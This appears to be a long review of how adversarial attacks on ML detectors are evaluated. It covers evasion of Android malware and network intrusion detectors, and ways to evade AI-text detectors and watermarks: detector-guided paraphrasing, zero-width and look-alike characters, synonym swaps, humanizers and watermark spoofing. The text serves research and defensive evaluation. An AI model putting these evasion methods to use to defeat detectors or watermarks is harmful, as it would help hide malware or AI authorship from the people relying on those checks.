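Every altered app that was successfully built evaded the detector, and altering one usually took less than 100 seconds. This 100% success rate excludes apps that could not be built because of errors in a programming tool. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to between 73.3% and 89.5%, depending on the detector and on how confident the attacker wanted its wrong classification to be. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to a research prototype and see no theoretical obstacle in them. That is a fair reason to exclude the failed builds when judging whether evasion is possible, but a weaker one when judging how practical it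 is.

Sec-SVM's developers measured its robustness by how many features an attacker must change. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that this overestimates its robustness, because a larger change in feature space need not mean a larger change to the app. Later measurements in *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) support this argument. An attack that edited features directly needed 6.2 changes on average against Sec-SVM and 1.0 against DREBIN, about six times as many. A repaired version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on real apps changed 26.6 features against Sec-SVM and 20.7 against DREBIN, less than a third more. A feature-space test can therefore also overstate the defence's robustness, because it treats every extra feature as extra work for the attacker.

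### Whether the altered apps still work

Pierazzi and colleagues designed their changes to preserve an app's behaviour, and checked that the altered apps installed and ran on a simulated phone. They call this a smoke test, which catches only gross damage. Scano and colleagues examined whether apps that pass such a test still behave as before. They ran each original and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, with software operating the app, and recorded crashes and calls to sensitive system functions. They counted an altered app as functional only if it made all the monitored calls that the original had made.

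Scano and colleagues tested Pierazzi and colleagues' attack and two others, ADE and AdvDroidZero. The original code of the first attack built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. They then repaired the code twice. ADE built none of their apps, so they used altered apps that its developers had released.

| Attack | Passes smoke test | Runs without errors | Behaves as before |
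|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

(The text of the paper gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.)

After the first repair, all 100 apps passed the smoke test, but none of the 50 tested further actually ran. A smoke test is therefore poor evidence that an attack is valid. AdvDroidZero's success rate against DREBIN was 84% counting every app that evaded the detector. Scano and colleagues estimate that it was 48% excluding broken apps. They multiplied the success rate by the share of apps that worked, which gives the wrong result if apps that evade the detector are more or less likely to be broken than the others.

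The audit has weaknesses too. Four of the 50 apps from the rival attack that Scano and colleagues were presenting failed the same test. They blame the testing and repackaging tools for all four, so some of the other attacks' failures may be false alarms as well. Some of the problems with the 2019 code may also come from changes in Android and the tools since then, because the same attack built at least 73% of its apps in the original experiment. Malware that waits longer than four minutes before acting could pass the test even if it were broken.

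DREBIN is still vulnerable despite this. The repaired attack always evaded it, and about two thirds of the tested apps behaved as before. A broken app that evades a detector is an invalid attack, but a few dozen working apps that evade it are enough to refute a claim that an informed attacker can't.

### What an attacker on a network can see, change and ask

An attack that works may still be one that nobody is in a position to carry out. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) examine this problem for systems that watch an organisation's network traffic for break-ins. They consider an attacker who already controls at least one computer inside the network and wants to spread unnoticed, and they ask how much power this attacker has over five things.

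The training data and the trained model are kept on some of the organisation's best-protected machines or with an outside vendor, so an attacker is unlikely to get access to either. An attacker is more likely to know the features, because most intrusion detectors analyse similar summaries of each connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, and an expert can guess many of them.

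Querying the detector is much harder than in image research. Each query sends suspicious traffic through a network that other defences also monitor, and the resulting alert goes to the security staff, not to the attacker. An attacker may learn something if the network automatically blocks whatever the detector flags. A rich and patient attacker might buy the same commercial product and experiment on it, but would still have to guess how the target has set it up.

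The fifth power concerns what the attacker can change. An attacker can delay or pad the traffic but can't edit the features, because the detector's software computes them. Anyone who had taken over that software could switch the detector off instead of evading it. Features also depend on one another. A connection of ten packets and 5,000 bytes averages 500 bytes a packet, so an attack that changes only the average, to 900, describes a connection that can't exist. Many published attacks don't account for such dependencies, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025).

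Apruzzese and colleagues' survey of the literature up to March 2021 has 39 entries. The attacker edits features in 34 of them and the traffic itself in only five. Eighteen entries assume the attacker has full knowledge of the trained model, and seven allow unlimited queries. In 22, nobody checked that the altered sample was still valid and malicious.

They consider one of the five traffic attacks fully realistic. Its attacker knew some of the features, had no feedback and altered only the traffic. This attack lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. They call another attack realistic but less feasible. It evaded detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries. They consider a poisoning attack unrealistic because the attacker could read and add to the training data. That attack cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. These figures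 come from different detectors and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by strength.

A detector's location can matter more than its design. Researchers had no inside knowledge of the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, but it ran on every user's computer, so they could test as many pages as they liked. They lowered one malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. A detector on a remote server would have let them test far fewer pages.

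More recent tests include some of these conditions. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) examines attacks on a car's internal network. It compares the signals before and after alteration to check whether the attack would still achieve its goal, and considers whether the attacker could send the altered messages in time. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds a condition missing from Apruzzese and colleagues' analysis, that modern detectors change as their operators retrain them.

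### Attacks that must also pass a drift detector

Malware and harmless software both change over time, so a classifier trained on last year's files gradually becomes unreliable. Some operators add a drift detector, which picks out files unlike the training data and passes them to a human analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot count an attack as successful only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500 most unusual files of the month.

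Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows a tenth of the training data and builds substitute models from it. In the Windows dataset, the attacker may change only the 17 of 2,381 features that can be altered without breaking the file, and may only increase them. The experiment still takes place in feature space, so no altered program was run. In the Android dataset, the attacker can switch on any of 16,978 features, which is generous to the attacker given how many altered apps broke in Scano and colleagues' audit.

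One of the two drift detectors, CADE, measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class. Larger changes raised the attacker's success rate up to a point, then lowered it, because very large feature values were unlike anything in the training data. The second detector, Transcendent, uses a file's distance from the boundary between the classes. It can rate a file far on the harmless side as typical even if CADE would rate the same file as unusual. Against Transcendent, large changes designed to fool the classifier worked better than changes designed to move malware towards the centre of the harmless class.

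The best attack on CADE can't become less successful as the limit on changes rises, because an attacker who is allowed a large change can always make a smaller one. The drop in success at higher limits therefore doesn't show that CADE gets safer as the attacker gets stronger. Athalye and colleagues treat a similar pattern in image tests as a sign of a weak attack. The attack on CADE applied one fixed change to all malware and optimised it against either the classifier or a stand-in for the drift detector, so an attack optimised against both together might do better.

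### What real attackers do

Evidence from the field is scarce and mostly concerns phishing. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues recount. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages (Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600), most of which were unlike anything in its training data. A small subset of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades, such as cropping and blurring.

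The same work describes Facebook's four-layer spam filter. The first layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter delays its response, which combines several layers, so a spammer may not learn why a message was caught, or even that a machine-learning model was involved.

This is good evidence that simple methods often suffice, but weaker evidence for the title's claim, because we can't tell from a finished phishing page how its author arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet. Public databases also include only the incidents that somebody noticed.

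In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) collected phishing messages over ten months that had passed every filter at five companies and that the recipients had then reported. These messages show that filters fail in practice, but not how often, because the sample excludes messages that the filters stopped and messages that fooled the recipients.

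Reports of attacks on real systems should be read with similar care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

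*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) regards simple changes made blindly, without gradients or queries, as the most practical threat to intrusion detectors. But an attacker without gradients may still be able to use the detector's responses to choose changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is much the same search as a gradient attack but with a cruder way of choosing candidates. A gradient attack in a test may therefore stand in for a slower attack in practice, as long as the real attacker can see the detector's response.

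### Worst case or cost

Researchers disagree about what this should mean for defences. Athalye and colleagues see no point in capping the attacker's computing power, and Carlini and colleagues want every defence tested against someone who knows how it works. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, reply that this standard leaves out the system around the model. A real attacker must first gain access and study the target, and a defender can notice and interrupt either step. In their view, reviewers demand near-perfect defences while accepting attacks that rest on implausible assumptions.

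Their main example is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse hides one forbidden request among many innocent-looking ones. With complete knowledge of the access log, the forbidden request succeeded 77% of the time and the covering requests 100%. With partial knowledge, the figures were 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of one week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. The comparison is rough, since one patient may generate several requests and staff also see some of their colleagues' work, but these factors are unlikely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

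Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models based on the resources an attack requires. Attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, so a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers can be worth having, because such attackers are more common. These resources are hard to measure, however, and ranking attacks by number of queries leaves out the time spent. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

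Attacks can also become much easier after the first success. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack took experts to build, but it then altered most apps in under two minutes each. The researchers warn that evasion could be sold as a service. By 2025, language-model agents had broken some image defences for less than four dollars each. Eykholt and colleagues propose catching attackers while they are still probing the model, and show that simple checks would stop existing attacks. Image detectors that watch for suspicious sequences of queries also stopped existing attacks, until Feng and colleagues designed an attack to evade them.

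The standard depends on what the developers claim. If they say a detector is robust, a single informed attacker with a working program refutes them, however rare such attackers are. If they say only that it makes attacks more expensive, the test should measure that expense, including the hours of skilled work and the cost of repeating the attack once someone has automated it. Very few developers have published such figures, so most claims about cost currently have even less evidence than claims about the worst case.

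## Detectors of AI-written text and the preservation of meaning

A person and a language model could produce the same words, so a detector of AI-written text has to rely on differences in what they tend to write. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that these differences will shrink as models improve, until even the best possible detector is unreliable.

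### A ceiling for every detector

Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that a machine does. Suppose only three texts exist. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions with no text in common have a TV of 1.

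TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate. In the example, flagging only the third text catches 40% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, and no other rule achieves a wider gap. The ROC curve can therefore never rise more than TV above the diagonal, which limits the area under it:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5 the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and for TV = 0.2 it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts when TV = 0.5 and 21% when TV = 0.2. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

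*Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2, which is the earlier bound for overlapping classes when the perturbation budget is zero.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve, and nobody can calculate TV for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, after sorting all tokens (words and parts of words) into five groups and keeping only the group labels. By this estimate, larger models were closer to human text. But grouping can only hide differences, so the estimated distance could fall even if the real one did not.

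Chat models complicate detection further, because their developers train them to be good assistants rather than to write like a typical person. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested Binoculars, a detector that compares how two related language models score a text. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 91.7% of texts by the chat version of Mistral-7B and 62.3% of those by the version without chat training. A more useful model may therefore be easier to detect, although an attacker can choose the less useful one.

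### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to judge. If the distributions of human and AI text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of texts from each approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

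Suppose 55% of a bot's posts have some trait, compared with 45% of a person's. For a single post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the AUROC can't exceed 0.595. For 100 independent posts, TV is about 0.68 and the AUROC limit is about 0.95. Even with 100 posts, a rule that flags accounts with at least 57 such posts has a false positive rate of about 1% but catches only about 38% of bots.

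In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, judging texts in pairs instead of one at a time raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound also holds for a collection of 100 posts, but the TV is larger for the collection than for a single post. Their pessimistic conclusion requires a small TV for the detector's entire input, while Chakraborty and colleagues' optimistic one requires enough samples from a single source that aren't too dependent on one another. Someone investigating a social media account may have such samples, but a teacher with one essay doesn't, and the sentences of an essay depend heavily on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but it then requires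 more of them. *Who Wrote This?* adds that a longer text may contain more evidence, but that the formula for the lowest error doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero.

The provider of a language model can also deliberately increase the distance, for example with a watermark. At each step, the provider secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and makes the model favour green ones, which the detector then counts. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes another method, retrieval, in which the provider stores every text its model produces and checks whether a new text closely matches one of them. Krishna and colleagues say that the impossibility proof doesn't apply to retrieval. More exactly, the bound still holds, but TV is close to 1 because people rarely write something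 that closely matches a stored text.

### What an altered text has to keep

A student who alters a chatbot's essay to evade a detector needs the result to make sense and read fluently. For the attack to be valid, the text must also still be the machine's work. The trivial attack is to replace the essay with one the student writes, but then the detector makes no error in accepting it.

How much of the original meaning an attack must preserve depends on the attacker's goal. Someone spreading a particular false story has to keep the story, while a student who submits an AI-written essay only needs a good essay on the set topic and may not care whether it still makes the same points. A test that requires the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original therefore leaves out some attacks that would work for the student.

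If a second machine rewrites machine-written text, the result is still entirely machine-written. Text rewritten by a person is harder to classify. Changing a few words doesn't make a student the author of a chatbot's essay, but rewriting every sentence and keeping only the outline arguably does. There is no obvious point in between at which the true label changes.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that whether a text should be labelled AI-written depends on what the detector is for. Suppose a teacher receives 100 essays: 60 written by students without help, 30 written by students and then polished by a chatbot, and 10 written by a chatbot. A detector flags all 10 chatbot-written essays and 15 of the polished ones. If the school bans all use of AI, the detector has flagged no essay wrongly but has missed 15 of the 40 that broke the rule. If the school allows polishing, the detector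 has found every violation but has wrongly flagged 15 of the 90 permitted essays, or 17%.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that schools set a strict limit on false positives, so that a detector is unlikely to flag work that students have only had corrected. But they measure false positives on untouched human writing, so meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that a detector will rarely flag corrected work. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cite an experiment by Saha and Feizi in which an older detector, with a threshold chosen for overall accuracy, flagged 6.8% of human texts before a language model lightly edited them and 40.9% afterward.

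### Paraphrasing, and how testers check the meaning

Krishna and colleagues built a paraphraser called DIPPER and applied it once to passages of 300 tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities, detected 70.3% of GPT-2 texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after paraphrasing at DIPPER's strongest setting. Detection of a watermark fell from 100% to 57.2%. OpenAI's classifier already missed most of the texts before the attack, and its detection rate fell from 21.6% to 14.8%.

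Krishna and colleagues counted the meaning as preserved if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same passage. At the strongest paraphrasing setting, 94.3% of paraphrases passed. Random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09 on average, so the score detects a change of content. But it averages numerical representations of the words and ignores their order, so "the teacher accused the student" and "the student accused the teacher" would get a perfect similarity score. The researchers also had people compare the texts, and the ratings supported the automatic results.

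Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked text with DIPPER. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of the watermark fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round and to below 20% after five. People then rated how well paraphrases of 20 passages preserved the content. After five rounds, 61% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, where a 4 allows small factual changes. If those ratings are typical, at least 41% of the fifth-round texts both evaded the detector and kept most of their meaning, since more than 80% evaded it and only 39% were rated below 4. That is enough to refute a claim that the watermark survives paraphrasing, but this minimum is about half the success rate suggested by evasion alone.

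Retrieval withstood a single round of paraphrasing much better. With 15 million stored texts and a 1% false positive rate, it found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Repeated paraphrasing got many more texts past it. Retrieval also requires the provider to store its users' conversations, and it can't detect text from models that people run on their own computers.

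Unlike these paraphrasers, which were not designed to fool a particular detector, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to guide the rewriting. At each step, a language model proposes up to 50 possible next tokens, the detector scores the text with each one added, and the attacker keeps the token that makes the text look most human to the detector. The attacker needs no access to the detector under attack, because text altered to fool one detector often fools others. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, with OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large, a different detector from the one under attack, as the guide.

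| Detector | No attack | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (word probabilities) | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| RADAR (trained against a paraphraser) | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average relative drop of 87.88% across eight detectors, but five of the eight caught less than a third of the texts before any attack. The results for the watermarks and MAGE are the most informative because those detectors worked well before the attack.

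The check on meaning was weaker than the earlier ones. It used no human raters, only the language model GPT-4o, which rated 87% of the guided paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o gave a 5 to a paraphrase that changed "only available for initial support" to "only accessible through limited channels", which is a different claim about the product.

Ordinary paraphrasing is much less effective against newer detectors. Shill and Nandi paraphrased texts from RAID once with DIPPER and tested nine detectors. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing made the machine texts more alike, which improved their average ranking but left fewer with very high scores. A tester who reported only the AUROC would have concluded that the attack helped the detector. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also found that light rewriting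 by a small model can make text easier to detect, because it adds that model's own patterns. Paraphrasers built to evade detection still work. Shill and Nandi cite one, trained by reinforcement learning, that cut average detection to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

### Swapping characters

An attacker can also replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert zero-width characters between letters. The page looks unchanged, so the meaning, fluency and authorship are preserved, but the detector receives a very different sequence of tokens.

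Attacks that insert zero-width characters or look-alike letters test whether the operator cleans the text before scoring it, and they reveal little about whether the detector can tell human from machine writing. Shill and Nandi removed the zero-width characters, converted the look-alike letters back and left the detectors' thresholds unchanged. Cleaning restored 97% of the zero-width texts exactly, and every detector returned to its normal performance on them. By Pierazzi and colleagues' rule that an attack must survive preprocessing, the zero-width attack is valid only against a detector that reads raw text. Cleaning has to be done carefully, because converting letters with a larger standard table of look-alikes made four of the nine detectors flag more untouched human texts.

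Replacing words with synonyms can't be undone in this way. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% at a 1% false positive rate. By an automatic score, the resulting text was closer in meaning to the original than DIPPER's paraphrases were.

Shill and Nandi also attacked the human texts, which most tests leave unchanged. With thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, a detector based on average word probability flagged 98% of human texts with added zero-width characters, and Binoculars flagged 62%. These are clearly false positives, because a person wrote every word. Binoculars also flagged 14% of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, but these are less clearly errors, because much of the wording came from a machine.

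Some attackers try to get human writing flagged as AI-generated. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and worked out which words it favoured after each of 181 common words. A person could then use this knowledge to write text that the detector would attribute to the model, for example to embarrass the model's developer. This attack is valid only if a person really wrote the text, which is the reverse of the condition for evasion.

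### The design of RAID

The RAID benchmark covers far more conditions than most tests of text detectors. Dugan and colleagues collected human texts of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poetry, and had 11 language models write counterparts. They used four settings for how the models picked each word and applied 11 attacks, which produced more than six million texts. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and can't query it. Dugan and colleagues reviewed the altered texts by hand and made only a small share of the possible changes to keep the attacks inconspicuous.

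Each detector's threshold was meant to be set so that it flagged 5% of the human texts, but ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not be set to flag less than 16.9%. The table gives the detection rates of four other detectors at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
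| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |

No attack was the worst for every detector, so a test with only one or two attacks could have ranked the detectors very differently. Some of the largest drops in detection involved no attack. Anyone who runs an open model can turn on a setting that discourages it from repeating words, and this setting lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points.

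A 5% false positive rate would still mean accusing ten of every 200 honest students, and Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors for punishment. They also expected developers to tailor their detectors to the public RAID benchmark. *MELD* (2026) reports that GPTZero detected 98.4% of RAID's unattacked texts at a 5% false positive rate, up from 66.5% in the original test. With the attacks included and a 1% false positive rate, GPTZero detected 92.9%, and MELD, a new open detector, detected 99.2%. This is progress, but only against a fixed set of attacks that don't adapt to the detector.

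### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages and machine-written counterparts. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without a large drop in detection. It also still caught most texts run through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" sold for evading detectors, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were more vulnerable to it.

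Humanizers don't always produce usable text. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 of these tools, including how faithfully they preserve meaning, and found that many existing detectors miss the humanized text. All three work for Pangram, which says it has internal models with near-perfect accuracy on humanized text but doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated.

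Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors at their default settings. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by established writers before ChatGPT. Three recent models wrote the machine texts, either from a short prompt or by imitating the style of one of the writers after reading five of that writer's passages.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Missed, short prompt | Missed, imitation | Missed, scientific imitation |
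|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* quotes the guild's worry that skilled writers' work is too similar to AI text for detectors to tell them apart. Pangram and GPTZero's results are evidence against this, at least for passages of this length. Even with no errors in 495 passages, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because several passages came from each writer.

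The imitations fit Sadasivan and colleagues' argument better than the plain machine texts, since copying one person's style is meant to reduce the distance between machine and human text. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker had no first draft whose meaning had to be kept, and a machine wrote every word, so these misses count against any claim to recognise AI-written text in general. The figures count "mixed" verdicts as misses, and treating them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

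Epoch AI tried only this method, without paraphrasing or editing the imitations, and the attacker never used the detectors' outputs. An attacker who generated several imitations and submitted the one with the lowest detector score would probably succeed more often.

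## Checklists and standard test suites for reporting a defence

Few readers of a robustness claim can rerun the tests behind it, so they have to judge it by what the developers report. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a simple cipher to explain why surviving known attacks is not enough. Rot-13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and anyone can read the message by moving the letters back. A defender who moves them 14 places instead stops the known attack, but the new cipher is no safer. A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned this advice into a much longer checklist.

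### The tests and the errors they catch

Carlini and colleagues included each item on the list because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed. The table gives the main items.

| Test | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a ROC curve if the model can reject | The defence resists attack only by being inaccurate or rejecting too much |
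| Raise the budget until the attack always succeeds | The attack code is faulty |
| Double the number of steps | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare with one-step, black-box and random attacks | The gradients are misleading |
| Try adversarial images made on a similar undefended model | The defence hides its weaknesses from gradient attacks |
| Switch off the defence's randomness | The attack fails for some other reason |
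| Remove the defence and attack what is left | An incidental part of the model is blocking the attack |
| Try any new attack on a defence known to be broken | The new attack doesn't work on anything |
| Count an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it | Averages hide how many images are vulnerable |
| Release the code and the trained model | Mistakes that a paper doesn't reveal |

The first test is needed because a useless model can be perfectly robust. A classifier that labels every image a cat, for example, never changes its answer. Most developers report accuracy on unaltered images, but they rarely report an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel (2026) made that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or similar design, and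 12 points less accurate than the best undefended model of any design. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the defence reduces accuracy, because the larger one also reflects differences between the networks.

For a model that can reject inputs, the ROC curve shows what fraction of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects at each threshold. Carlini and colleagues add that in some settings a model is allowed to reject adversarial images but must still classify images with harmless noise.

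Raising the budget can show whether an attack is working properly. With no limit on change, an attacker can always replace the image with a real member of another class, so the success rate should reach 100%. A lower rate means that something is wrong with the attack, though reaching 100% at this budget is not evidence about the defence.

Carlini had recommended running iterative attacks for at least 1,000 steps. The 2019 checklist replaces this fixed minimum with a test of whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, so the number required depends on the defence. Attacks with full access usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, but Carlini and colleagues know of cases that needed a million.

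Counting errors image by image matters when attacks succeed on different images. Suppose a model is tested on ten images, and attack A fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack B on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves the model with 60% accuracy. The model classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%.

Releasing code saves other researchers a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Such re-tests are rare, and Carlini and colleagues counted about one for every ten papers that proposed a defence. They ask developers to release the trained model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input.

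### Spotting a faulty evaluation

Suppose a paper reports that a CIFAR-10 defence has 91% accuracy on unaltered images and 71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The paper contains this table of the model's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 78% | 64% | 55% | 40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 80% | 71% | 74% | 38% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 76% | 63% | 60% | 31% |
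| Black-box | 74% | 52% | 37% | 22% |

A reader can find five problems without running anything:

- At 8/255, a single step does more damage than 20 steps of PGD (64% against 71%).
- Doubling the steps from 20 to 40 lowers accuracy by another eight points, so the 20-step attack had not converged.
- Under 20-step PGD, accuracy rises from 71% to 74% when the budget doubles, although every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255.
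- The black-box attack beats every white-box attack at every budget.
- At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy should fall to 10%, but the best attack in the table leaves 22%.

The developers claim 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the table shows that it is at most 52%, because the black-box attack stayed within the budget and reduced accuracy to that level. Counting an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it would probably lower the figure further, but the developers would have to publish the results for each image. The table doesn't show how robust the defence is, because every attack in it may be weak.

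### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could pass every test, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known in 2019, did not satisfy every item. They begin the list with an instruction not to follow it mindlessly.

One of the checklist's examples sets a limit that a weak claim can still meet. According to this example, no one can credibly claim robustness on MNIST to ℓ2 changes of more than 9, because the median distance from a digit to the nearest digit with another label is less than that. Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector at 8.9, which is just within the limit but still large enough for the trivial attack on overlapping classes.

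By 2020 nearly all developers attempted adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences they chose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also found faulty evaluations in papers that had tried to follow the checklist. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, and proposed a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning.

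### How AutoAttack works

The AutoAttack suite is built around two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can leave the search stuck after a few iterations, however many more it runs. The automatic version, APGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

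One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If a model's logits are very large, its probability for the true class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its logits by a constant, which does not change any of its predictions.

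The other version uses a loss that such scaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

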